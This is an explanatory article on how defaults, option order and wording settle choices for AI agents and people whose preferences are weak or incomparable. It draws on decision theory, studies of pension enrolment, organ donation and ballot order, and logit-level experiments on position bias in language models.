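# How Framing, Position and Defaults Decide for AI Agents With Weak or No Preferences

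## What does it mean for nothing to settle a choice?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing websites, buying things, filling in forms or writing code. Much of this work consists of small choices that nobody gave instructions about, such as which of two equivalent software libraries to import or which delivery slot to take. Often neither the instructions nor the model's own values favour an option. The agent still picks one, and the order of the options, a value already in a form, or the wording of the request may determine which.

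Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room near the station, with breakfast, for at most 120 euros. The agent finds two rooms that each cost 110 euros with breakfast and are four minutes' walk from the platforms. One overlooks a quiet courtyard and the other a river, but the user didn't mention the view. The agent has to book one room, and nothing in the request gives it a reason to choose one over the other.

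### Whose preference is missing?

The user may have no preference. She would be equally content in either room, so asking her would not reveal a preference.

The user may instead have a preference that she did not state. For example, she may sleep badly and would take the courtyard at once. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, call a question undetermined when the stated preferences neither entail nor refute an answer. If a user has said that she prefers trains to buses and buses to planes, it follows that she prefers trains to planes. If she has said only that she prefers trains to both, the agent cannot infer whether she prefers buses or planes, though she may hold a firm view. A user with no preference and a user who has not mentioned that she sleeps badly send the same request, so the agent cannot tell them apart without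 asking or looking elsewhere, for instance at past bookings.

Now suppose the user adds "you decide". The choice then depends on the model's own values, meaning the tendencies to favour some outcomes over others that it acquired in training. These may not settle the choice either, because nothing in training bears on whether a courtyard is better than a river. In that case, neither the user nor the model has a preference.

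The model's values may also conflict. Say the courtyard hotel is a small family business and the river hotel uses far less energy, and training has produced some tendency to favour each of those things but no way to weigh one against the other. The model then has a preference on each count but none overall. There is some evidence that models hold more than one ranking at once. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on comparisons between pairs of jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives, with each pair in both orders and under several rewordings. It reports that several hidden rankings predict the answers better than one does. This suggests but doesn't prove that the models have conflicting values, because cities have only one true ranking by population,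 so a second ranking there would have to come from muddled knowledge.

### Preference, indifference and incomparability

Write A for the courtyard room and B for the river room. The basic relation is *weak preference*, A ≽ B, which means that the chooser holds A to be at least as good as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives the other two relations from it:

- *Strict preference*, A ≻ B: A ≽ B, and not B ≽ A.
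- *Indifference*, A ~ B: A ≽ B, and also B ≽ A. The options are exactly as good as each other.

Here, "weakly prefers" is a technical term meaning "likes at least as much", so someone who badly wants the courtyard also weakly prefers it. Someone who likes the courtyard slightly more than the alternative has a small but strict preference. If that preference is so small that listing the rooms in the other order reverses the choice, it is *fragile*.

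Two conditions on preferences do most of the work in economics and decision theory:

- *Completeness*: for every A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Completeness is the assumption that, for any two options, either one is better than the other or they are equal. Two options are *incomparable* when the chooser prefers neither and yet they are not equal.

The encyclopedia entry sorts incomplete preferences by how one could fill the gap. Sometimes there is exactly one way to fill it, which reflection or more information would uncover, as when a light sleeper has not yet thought about street noise. Sometimes there are several ways, and it is undetermined which one the person would end up with. In other cases nobody can fill the gap, as when a person cannot say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of one friend.

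### The small-improvement test

A user who is indifferent between the rooms and a user who finds them incomparable both first say that they prefer neither. We can tell these users apart by making one option slightly better. Let A+ be the courtyard room at 109 euros instead of 110.

1. The user prefers neither A nor B.
2. She prefers A+ to A, since it is the same room for a euro less.
3. She still does not prefer A+ to B.
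4. If A and B were equal, then step 2 and transitivity would make her prefer A+ to B, which contradicts step 3.
5. So A and B are not equal. They are incomparable.

Step 3 fails for two identical rooms on the same corridor. Taking a euro off one settles the choice, which is what it means to be indifferent between them. But a user torn between the courtyard and the river may well say that a euro off one room makes no difference to what she was torn about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published a version of the argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, and the best-known example is Joseph Raz's, in which a person chooses between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

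Sartre (1946) gives a grave example, a pupil in occupied France who had to choose between leaving to join the Free French Forces and staying with his mother. His brother had been killed in the German offensive of 1940, and his mother lived only for him. Staying was certain to help her, while leaving would serve a whole nation but might mean spending the war stuck in a Spanish camp or filling out forms in an office. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies the test to this case. If the pupil learned that his contribution to the fight would be slightly greater than he had supposed, he would still have no preference, so the options were not equal to begin with. Wang thinks more facts would not settle the choice either, because the pupil would be just as torn with a perfect forecast of both outcomes.

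Incomparable options need not be weighty. Wang's light example is a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, or Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Tossing a coin seems fine there and badly out of place for Sartre's pupil. The courtyard and the river belong with Lisbon and Barcelona. (Wang goes on to argue that agents designed as optimisers cannot recognise such cases at all.)

Philosophers disagree about what the test establishes. Some hold that one option is better or the two are equal, and that the chooser does not know which. Others hold that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so it may be indeterminate whether one option is better than, worse than or equal to the other. Ruth Chang accepts that none of these three relations holds but argues that the options can still be compared. On her view they stand in a fourth relation, "on a par", as Mozart and Michelangelo might for creativity.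 The vocabulary varies partly because of this disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls any pair that passes the test "incommensurable" and reserves "incomparable" for pairs that stand in no positive relation, not even parity.

A more practical worry is that step 4 relies on transitivity, which indifference can lack. In a row of a thousand coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbours. A drinker is therefore indifferent between every adjacent pair, yet she clearly prefers one end of the row to the other. Similarly, a user who says "still no preference" after a one-euro discount on a 110-euro room may just not care about a sum that small. Raising the discount in steps would address this. An indifferent user should switch at the first sum she notices, while someone who finds the rooms incomparable will still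 have no preference across a wide range of discounts.

Whether booking either of two incomparable rooms is *justified* depends on the standard. Under optimisation, as the encyclopedia uses the term, an option must be at least as good as every alternative, so neither room qualifies. Under the economist Amartya Sen's weaker standard, maximisation, an option qualifies as long as no alternative is better, so both rooms do.

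### Picking without a reason

"Picking and Choosing", a 1977 paper by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, gave these situations their standard name, picking. A person *chooses* among options when what she takes is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them" (quoted in Sunstein, *Picking vs. Choosing*). She *picks* when her preferences are symmetrical and she takes one anyway. *Opting*, a later essay by Ullmann-Margalit, gives the example of a guest who may take one candy from a bowl of identical candies. The guest prefers one candy to none but has no reason to take any particular candy. Leibniz concluded that there can be no choice in such cases, because a choice needs a reason.

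Ullmann-Margalit defines picking by the balance of reasons and explicitly distinguishes it from deciding something trivial. *Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) describes the cases in which the 1977 paper defends picking as rational. In one, a shopper takes one of several identical cans of pickles. In another, a person faces two doors that look the same, with a treasure behind one of them. The outcome matters a great deal, but the person has no reason to prefer either door. The paper also defends picking by someone who could compare hotels in detail but books one without doing so to save effort. Saving effort is a weaker defence for an AI agent, which can read forty hotel pages in the time a traveller needs for one.

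Sartre's pupil does not fit the definition neatly, because he has strong reasons on both sides and they are not symmetrical. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose*, a 2025 paper, calls such situations Hard Cases, where reasons support each option but weighing them against each other does not settle the choice. Still, like the guest at the candy bowl, he has more than one option left after consulting every reason he has.

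The limiting case is Buridan's ass, a hungry animal that starves exactly midway between two equal heaps of hay because it has no reason to walk to one rather than the other. The ass appears nowhere in the writings of John Buridan, the fourteenth-century philosopher. According to Sketchplanations' *Buridan's Ass*, his name was attached to it after his death, possibly as a parody, and versions of the dilemma go back at least to Aristotle. *God's problem of multiple choice* (2005) replaces the ass with a robot that follows only logic and so approaches neither haystack. It argues that no rational being would share the robot's fate, because standing still is a third choice and a worse one than either haystack. Reason therefore rules out starving, even though it gives no grounds for choosing one haystack over the other. In the same way, an agent that books nothing because two rooms are equally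 good has failed its user.

Someone with no reason to prefer one haystack over another still has to walk to a particular one. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser point out that a picker therefore needs some means of selection. One option is to flip a coin, which *Why Be Random?* describes as permissible on the Bayesian picture of rational choice only when the options are equally attractive. But Jon Elster observes in his contribution to the Tanner Lectures that before a lottery can decide anything, someone must match the options to its outcomes, such as by deciding which of two rooms is heads. A second lottery could settle that, but its outcomes would need matching too, so at some stage somebody has to pick. A *tie-break rule* is whatever selects an option when reasons do not, whether or not anyone decided on it. For the shopper, it may be which can is nearest to her hand.

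### Where the tie-break enters for an agent

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The *prompt* is all the text the model receives before it writes. For the booking agent, this includes the user's request, instructions from the company that built the product, and the list of hotels. The model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token that could come next. (Economists also use "logit" for a formula that gives choice probabilities, which causes confusion, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.) *Temperature* controls how strongly sampling favours the highest-scoring token. As it falls towards zero, the choice converges on that token (*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, 2026).

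An agent that has to answer "1" or "2" will output one of them. A choice in which the agent's reasons favour no option, or favour one only slightly, is a *near-tie*, and in a near-tie even a slight influence on the scores can decide the answer. Lowering the temperature reduces the variation in the output, as *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) says of a temperature of zero, but the agent may then pick the same room every time without any better reason for choosing it.

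One important feature of the task is whether the agent has to answer at all. In a *forced choice*, the task accepts only one of the listed options, with no way to abstain, call a tie or ask. A booking page with two buttons and no message box is a forced choice for an agent that has no other way to reach the user. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) also use forced choices. They describe two states of the world to a model, ask which it would prefer, and tell it to respond with only "A" or "B". A single answer cannot show that the model has no preference, which is one reason they repeat the question, swap the order and record how often each option wins. They interpret the greater decisiveness of larger models as a form of emerging completeness. By their own definition, however, completeness allows indifference, so a model that was indifferent between two options could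 still have complete preferences.

*Indecision Modeling* (2020) illustrates how a forced answer can hide indecision. In its model, a respondent first draws one of three responses: option 1, option 2 or "undecided". If the draw is "undecided" and the question does not allow it, the respondent either draws again until a definite answer comes up or picks at random. Suppose the initial chances are 30% for option 1, 10% for option 2 and 60% for "undecided", and that redrawing and random picking are equally likely. Option 1 will then get 67.5% of the forced answers and option 2 will get 32.5%, which looks like a roughly two-to-one preference even though the respondent is undecided most of the time.

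The layout of the options also matters. A *position effect* is a change in the agent's selection caused only by where an option appears in the list. For example, an agent choosing between a courtyard room and a river room might book whichever one the site lists first. A *default* is an option or value that takes effect unless the chooser changes it. If the travel-insurance box on a booking form is already ticked and the agent submits the form unchanged, the user has bought insurance, though the agent may never have compared having it with not having it.

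*Framing* is a difference in wording that leaves the options and their outcomes the same. For example, an agent might read on one site that nine in ten guests would stay again, and on another that one in ten would not. If it books the room under the first description but not the second, the framing decided. Some changes in wording are harder to classify. Hosseini and colleagues treat the effect of adding "if known" to the end of a question about someone's preferences as framing. The preferences stay the same, but the added words also hint that "unknown" is an acceptable answer, so they change what the model may reply as well as the wording.

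## How do defaults, order and wording affect people with weak preferences?

Psychologists and economists studied defaults, position effects and framing in people long before anyone tested them on language models. All three are likely to matter more when preferences are weak, because a small influence can outweigh only a small preference. Suppose a booking site lists the courtyard room first, and this adds as much to its appeal as a two-euro discount. A guest who would pay twenty euros extra for the river room still books it, but one who would pay only one euro extra now books the courtyard room. The order therefore changes more bookings when more guests prefer the river room by less than two euros.

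On this account, people with weak preferences switch more often even if they are no more suggestible than others. They may also be more suggestible, because a guest with no opinion of her own could take the site's ordering as a sign of quality.

### Pensions and organ donation

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its 401(k) unless they declined. New employees had previously had to sign up for the 401(k), a retirement account that workers pay into from their salaries. Choi, Laibson and colleagues put the resulting rise in participation at 48 percentage points among new hires and 11 points across the whole company, fifteen months after the change.

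The company also set defaults for people who expressed no preference: a contribution of 3% of pay, invested in a low-risk money market fund. Many of the new employees kept both settings, but few people hired earlier had picked that combination, so it is unlikely that the default simply matched what the new employees wanted. Madrian and Shea compared people hired before and after the change, without random assignment, but differences between one year's recruits and the next are unlikely to explain a gap of 48 points.

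In the best-known study of defaults, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online in 2003 whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where residents were not donors unless they signed up, and 42% agreed to donate. In a second group, which imagined a state where residents were donors unless they objected, 82% agreed. A third group had to answer with no default, and 79% agreed. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort explains little of the gap. The third group's result also suggests that the gap arose mainly because the non-donor default held back people who would otherwise have agreed.

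Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. Effective consent ran from 4% to 28% where people had to opt in, and from 86% to almost 100% where they had to opt out. This famous comparison is weaker evidence about choice than the experiment, because the consent figure in an opt-out country counts everyone who has not objected, including people who have never thought about it. The estimated effect on actual donations was far smaller, a rise from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. Families in most countries can still refuse. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the field evidence, treats presumed consent as one of many factors, including the hospital infrastructure for collecting and transplanting organs.

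Some people have no settled view on organ donation. When Virginia required residents to state a decision, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided.

### The average effect and its spread

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 results from 35 articles, covering 73,675 people. Each result compared an opt-out default with an opt-in default. The pooled effect was *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), meaning that average answers under the two defaults differed by about two thirds of a standard deviation, a measure of how much answers typically vary. In yes-or-no choices, the difference was about 27 percentage points. These figures compare opposite defaults, so they don't show the effect of having a default rather than none.

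The results varied widely. Of the 58, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significant in the opposite direction. By a measure called *I*², 98% of this variation was beyond what chance differences between samples would produce. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this spread with earlier writing that had called default effects "law-like". A designer who knows only the average effect can't predict very well what a particular default will do.

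### Advice, effort and the reference point

Researchers usually explain default effects through three channels, which can operate together.

People may take the default as advice. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006), participants who favoured organ donation were more likely to make it the default when they imagined setting policy. Participants who learned which default a policymaker had set inferred what the policymaker thought people should do. Someone who reads a default as a recommendation may therefore be right. Madrian and Shea likewise suspected that some employees took the company's default contribution rate and fund as investment advice. This effect depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

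Changing a default also takes effort. *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults*, by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, models a worker for whom opting out takes more effort on some days than on others. Waiting for an easier day can then make sense, and procrastination makes the wait longer. In this model, a default far from what workers want can leave procrastinators better off than a mediocre one, because they opt out of it sooner.

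Finally, people can come to judge other options by comparing them with the default. An employee enrolled at 3% may see a higher rate as a loss of take-home pay and a lower one as a loss of savings. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size (loss aversion), so both changes look worse than they would without a default.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design would have engaged each channel. Effects were larger where the coders saw more implied advice (by 0.32 standard deviations for each point on a scale from 0 to 2) and where they thought people would see the default as the existing state of affairs (by 0.31). Ratings for effort made no detectable difference. Effort could still matter, because the coders were inferring what participants thought from descriptions of the studies, and few of the studies varied effort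 much. Real policies vary it more. Chile, for example, went from a tick box for refusing organ donation to a notarised statement. *I*² stayed at 92% even after accounting for the channels and the subject matter.

Two of these explanations could apply to a chooser that does not tire. Advice could apply in full, because it depends on an inference about why somebody set the value. If a booking form arrives with "two guests" already filled in, a tireless agent may still reasonably conclude that somebody meant it. The reference point could also apply, but only if the chooser gives losses extra weight, and experiments are needed to establish whether a language model does.

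Boredom and procrastination should not keep an AI agent on a default, but other kinds of effort still can, such as extra steps in which something can go wrong or a form that only a notary can complete. *The Limits of Defaults* provides some evidence that haste matters in people. In four experiments, one of them preregistered with a nationally representative sample, making the desired action the default helped more when people decided quickly. With longer decision times, the advantage was trivial or absent. But an agent with plenty of time may still be swayed by a default, because an agent that treats the default as information has no reason to disregard it after further thought.

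Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, show that a planner must know whether people keep a default from preference or by mistake to work out the best policy. Depending on the answer, the planner should either set the default that the fewest people will leave or push people to choose for themselves.

### First place on the ballot

Elections are a better test of weak preference than pension plans, because on the same day a person may vote in some races they know a lot about, such as the one for president, and others they know nothing about, such as the one for county judge.

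Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, analysed 118 races from 1992 in three Ohio counties, which rotated the order of names from precinct to precinct. They found statistically significant order effects in 57 races, or 48%. These nearly always favoured the candidate listed first, by an average of 2.5 percentage points. In Franklin County, Bill Clinton's share of the presidential vote was only 0.46 points higher when his name came first than when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In each of two state supreme court races in the same county, being listed first added about 5 points to a candidate's share.

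Name order had larger effects when the ballot gave no party labels, when newspapers had said little about the race, when no incumbent was standing, and in counties where voters knew less about politics. Miller and Krosnick suggest that voters look mainly for reasons to support each candidate and tire as they go down the list, so they find more reasons to support the early names. A voter who knows nothing about the candidates may settle for the first acceptable name.

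California provides a stronger design. Since 1975, state officials have drawn the letters of the alphabet from a lottery container to set the order of candidates, then rotated that order through the 80 assembly districts. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used the lottery to estimate the gain from first place for 473 candidates between 1978 and 2002. Their averages, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets, were:

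| Election | Nonpartisan candidates | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.95 (0.30) | −0.06 (0.53) | 0.05 (0.46) |
| Primary | 3.44 (0.78) | 2.16 (0.46) | 1.89 (0.32) |

Candidates gain from being listed first in primaries and nonpartisan races, where party labels can't help voters choose. In a primary, every candidate on the list belongs to the same party, and in a nonpartisan race the ballot shows no party labels. In a general election, a voter who knows nothing else about the candidates can go by party.

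Ho and Imai also explain why Krosnick, Miller and Tichy had estimated that George W. Bush did 9.5 percentage points better in California in 2000 when listed first than when listed last. California draws a random ballot order only once per election, and that year the rotation across districts happened to put Bush first in districts with more registered Republicans. Voters registered before the election, so ballot order could not have caused this imbalance. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the other places, the gain fell to about one point and was no longer significant.

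Their results do not fully fit the information account. They found no clear relationship between the size of the effect and the prominence of the office, although voters presumably know less about candidates for state treasurer than for governor. The only nonpartisan office in their data was the superintendent of education, so its larger effect could come from the missing party labels, the obscurity of the post, or both.

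A two-point gain from ballot position can decide a close race. *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes* (Koppell and Steen, 2004) found that candidates in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary did best when listed first in 71 of 79 contests. In seven of those, the advantage was larger than the winner's margin. Ho and Imai estimate that order might have changed the winner in up to 12% of the California primaries they examined. *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* (MacInnis, Miller and colleagues, 2021) also found an advantage for candidates listed first.

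Ho and Imai's explanation is that some voters stop early because reading about each further candidate takes mental effort. A language model needs almost no extra computation to read a list of eight names. If agents still favour certain positions, they probably do so for a different reason.

### First place in a tasting

Voters may have had a preference, but a tasting can remove that doubt by making the options identical. In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) gave people two to five samples of the same wine, one after another, and asked which they liked best. Tasters favoured the first by a wide margin. In the longer sequences, people who knew a lot about wine also tended to favour the last.

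The result is useful because nothing about the wine could have justified the choice. Expert tasters were affected too, which makes sense because there was no difference for them to detect. The result also shows that the favoured position depends on the task. Miller and Krosnick note that people tend to pick the last option when they hear a list read aloud and the first when they see it.

### Wording and arbitrary numbers

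The standard demonstration of framing is the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes, described by deaths instead. Under the first, 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

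The outcomes are the same in both versions, since saving 200 out of 600 means that 400 die. Both programmes also save 200 people on average, because the risky one has a one-third chance of saving all 600. Anyone who cares only about the expected number of deaths is indifferent, so the wording only has to shift people's attitude to risk. Framing effects on risky choices seem to be smaller than default effects in general. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that put these framing effects at *d* = 0.31.

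Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, studied how people value products after considering an arbitrary price. They showed students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Nearly all the students still valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

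A second experiment used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. One group of participants first considered whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and another group considered 50 cents. Both groups then named the payment they would want for listening for various lengths of time. The 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for about 60. Both groups sensibly asked for more money for longer noises.

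The title refers to valuations whose level was arbitrary, but with later answers that were coherent with that level and with each other. An observer who saw only the later answers could easily conclude that the person had held a stable price all along, so orderly choices are poor evidence that a preference existed before the first question. The strength of the effect is disputed, however. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, ran similar tests and found only weak effects of the starting number.

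### How large are the effects outside the journals?

Defaults, ordering and framing are *nudges*, ways of presenting options that steer choice without removing options or changing what they are worth. Published estimates of nudges' effects may be too high, because journals are more likely to print positive results.

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies in *The effectiveness of nudging* and estimated an average effect of *d* = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and got an adjusted estimate of 0.04, which is close to zero. They noted that some nudges might still work, because the results varied so much.

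In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of the problem of selective publication by using both published and unpublished trials from two American "nudge units", teams that run trials for government agencies. Across 126 trials, nudges raised the share of people taking the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a set of trials from academic journals. They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and much of the rest to differences in what the nudge units and academic researchers tested.

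The estimate for defaults should not be shrunk by the same factor. The government trials mostly changed letters, emails and other messages, and a reminder in a letter works only if somebody acts on it, whereas a default takes effect without any action. When Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies, their correction raised the pooled default effect from 0.68 to 0.80, though they advise caution because such checks are unreliable when results vary so widely. Still, the pension result came from a real workplace, and the largest study in their set was a randomised trial of 41,952 German households choosing an electricity tariff. The evidence for sizeable default effects is better than the evidence for nudges in general.

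### Do weaker preferences mean larger effects?

A direct test would measure how strongly people prefer an option, then randomly vary the default or the order. Jachimowicz and colleagues could not examine whether preference strength changes the effect of defaults across their 58 results, because too few studies had recorded it. They found larger default effects in consumer choices and smaller ones in environmental choices, and speculate that people may hold their views about products less firmly.

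The ballot studies come closer to testing the effect of weak preferences. In California, the order of names hardly affects major-party candidates in general elections, where most voters have a party to go by, but it does affect them in primaries. In Ohio, the effect was larger where publicity and political knowledge were lower. But these studies measure information, which is only a proxy for strength of preference. A voter can strongly support a candidate she knows little about, or know both candidates well and be unable to decide.

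That last voter resembles Sartre's pupil, who had strong reasons on both sides, and there is the least human evidence about people like him. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that someone who finds a decision important but has no settled preference will work harder at it, so a default that works by saving effort should influence them less. But the same person might be more inclined to take a default as advice. The studies support the general view that effects are larger when preferences are weaker, most clearly where people have little information to base a choice on, but they do not establish how quickly the effects shrink as preferences grow stronger.

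## What breaks a near-tie inside a language model?

The order of a list seems to sway people most when their preferences are weak, and something similar happens in language models. Researchers can check this more directly in a model than in people, because the model computes a score for every answer it could give, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read those scores.

### From scores to a choice

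Suppose a site lists two rooms and the agent must reply "1" or "2". A formula called the *softmax* turns the model's logits into probabilities. If uᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature, then:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

The sum runs over all tokens, so the probabilities add up to one. The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities. When "1" and "2" have nearly all the probability between them, only the gap between their logits matters:

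P("1") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u₁ − u₂)/τ))

At a temperature of 1, equal logits give each of two answers a 50% chance. A lead of one logit gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of five gives it 99.3%.

Economists use the same formula for people. In a *random utility model*, each option has a fixed worth to the chooser plus a random disturbance that varies between occasions, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that softmax sampling is exactly such a model. If you add to each logit an independent random number from the bell-like Gumbel distribution, multiplied by the temperature, and pick the token with the highest total, each token's chance of being picked equals its softmax probability. With two tokens, the difference between the Gumbel draws follows an S-shaped logistic curve,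 and the formula for P("1") gives the chance that this difference doesn't overturn the lead of "1".

An economist has to infer the fixed worth from people's choices but can read it directly from an open-weight model. But the algebra in the proof holds for any logits, so it can't show that a logit measures how good a room is. Anything that raises the logit of "1" counts as utility in this sense, including "1" coming first.

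### A bonus for coming first

We can separate the two influences by writing the gap between the logits as a sum. Let *d* be what the courtyard room is worth to the model minus what the river room is worth, in logits. Let *b* be a bonus that goes to whichever room the site lists first. At a temperature of 1:

- Courtyard listed first: P(courtyard) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b)))
- Courtyard listed second: P(courtyard) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − b)))

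A negative *b* favours the second room. The table shows the probability of booking the courtyard room when *b* = 1.

| Preference for the courtyard (*d*) | Temperature 1, listed first | Temperature 1, listed second | Temperature 0.1, listed first | Temperature 0.1, listed second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

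Swapping the rooms shifts the gap by two logits in every row, which divides the odds of booking the courtyard room by about seven. This barely matters when the odds start at 400 to 1, but it makes the river room the favourite when they start at about 3 to 1. Some effect remains even with a strong preference. Over a thousand bookings with *d* = 5, the agent would take the river room two or three times in one layout and about 18 times in the other.

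Lowering the temperature makes position matter less for clear preferences and more for weak ones. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent always takes the option with the higher total. If *d* is larger than *b*, it books the courtyard room in both layouts. If *b* is larger than the size of *d*, it books whichever room comes first. With *d* = 0.2, the agent leans towards the courtyard, but its answers at low temperature don't show this fragile preference.

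With access to the logits, two layouts are enough to find both quantities. Suppose the first-listed room leads by 1.2 logits when it is the courtyard and by 0.8 when it is the river. The bonus for being listed first is half the sum of the two leads, or 1.0, and the preference for the courtyard is half their difference, or 0.2.

### Investments in mirrored menus

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and in standard deviation, a measure of risk. For example, a model might choose between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The model had to answer with a single token, "A" or "B", without reasoning first.

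Some menus offered the same portfolio twice. Here *d* is zero, and an unbiased model would split its probability evenly between the two labels. Nine of the twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average. This bias does no harm here, since both labels lead to the same investment.

For the seven open-weight models, they also compared each menu with its mirror image. A choice counted as fixed by position if the model took the same slot in both layouts, and so a different portfolio each time. Each model received 180 pairs of each kind.

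| Menu | Average strength of preference (logits) | Fixed by position, all seven models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | 6.1 | 0 of 1,260 | 0% |
| Higher return comes with more risk | 4.2 | 14% | 4% to 20% |
| Portfolios equated in utility | 1.8 | 42% | 27% to 59% |

As the bonus model predicts, position did not override an obviously better investment in any model, and it mattered most where the preference was weakest. The 42% would probably be higher at exact ties, because the portfolios in the last row were equal only according to a fitted utility formula, and the models still preferred one to the other by 1.8 logits on average.

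The average bonus ranged from −0.57 logits for Gemma 4, which favoured the second slot, to 1.38 for Qwen 3 (14B). Models also differ in how strongly their logits respond to money, so dividing each bonus by the model's weight on a percentage point of return makes the bonuses comparable. For returns of around 10%, first place is worth a little over two percentage points to Qwen 3 (14B), and second place is worth less than half a point to Gemma 4. Llama 3.1 (8B) has the smallest bonus in logits, 0.17, but it responds so weakly to return that first place is worth about five points.

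Treating *b* as constant is a simplification. When Buchanan and Foster drew a different sample of menus, the average bonus for Qwen 3 (8B) went from 0.30 to about −1, so the model switched from favouring the first slot to favouring the second. The bonus can also be much larger at an exact tie. For Qwen 3 (14B), the answers on identical portfolios imply an average gap of more than seven logits between the labels, five times its bonus on ordinary menus. Perhaps the model detects the duplicate and applies a learned convention for ties, but the experiment doesn't test this.

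When four of the smaller models explained their thinking before answering, the bonus grew in three of them, for example from 0.17 to 2.63 logits in Llama 3.1 (8B). In the fourth, it changed sign and grew in magnitude. The models also responded more strongly to return, but the bonus grew by a larger factor in all four.

### Right answers and matters of taste

Reasoning does reduce position bias when a question has a correct answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every question of a standard multiple-choice test in the first slot, then in the second, and so on, and measured the gap in accuracy between the best slot and the worst. When models answered directly in English, the gap was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the gap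 to 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but did not change it for GPT-5.2. Models that produce long reasoning before they answer showed almost no position bias.

The bonus model suggests one explanation for the difference between the two experiments. Working through a factual question usually uncovers a reason to prefer one answer, so *d* grows and the bonus stops mattering, but there is no such reason to uncover when two rooms are equally good. This can't be the whole explanation, because Buchanan and Foster tested reasoning only in small models, which may also reason badly.

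Other work on questions with right answers fits the same account. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes 2023 experiments in which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reordered the options and saw accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75%. They conjectured that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three answers. The same paper describes a July 2026 study by Tamba, who could detect position bias only where a model got between about 60% and 95% of questions right. The bonus model explains the upper limit, since a language model that gets nearly every question right has few near-ties, but it doesn't explain the lower limit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that when models judge two pieces of writing, position bias is likewise strongest if the two are close in quality.

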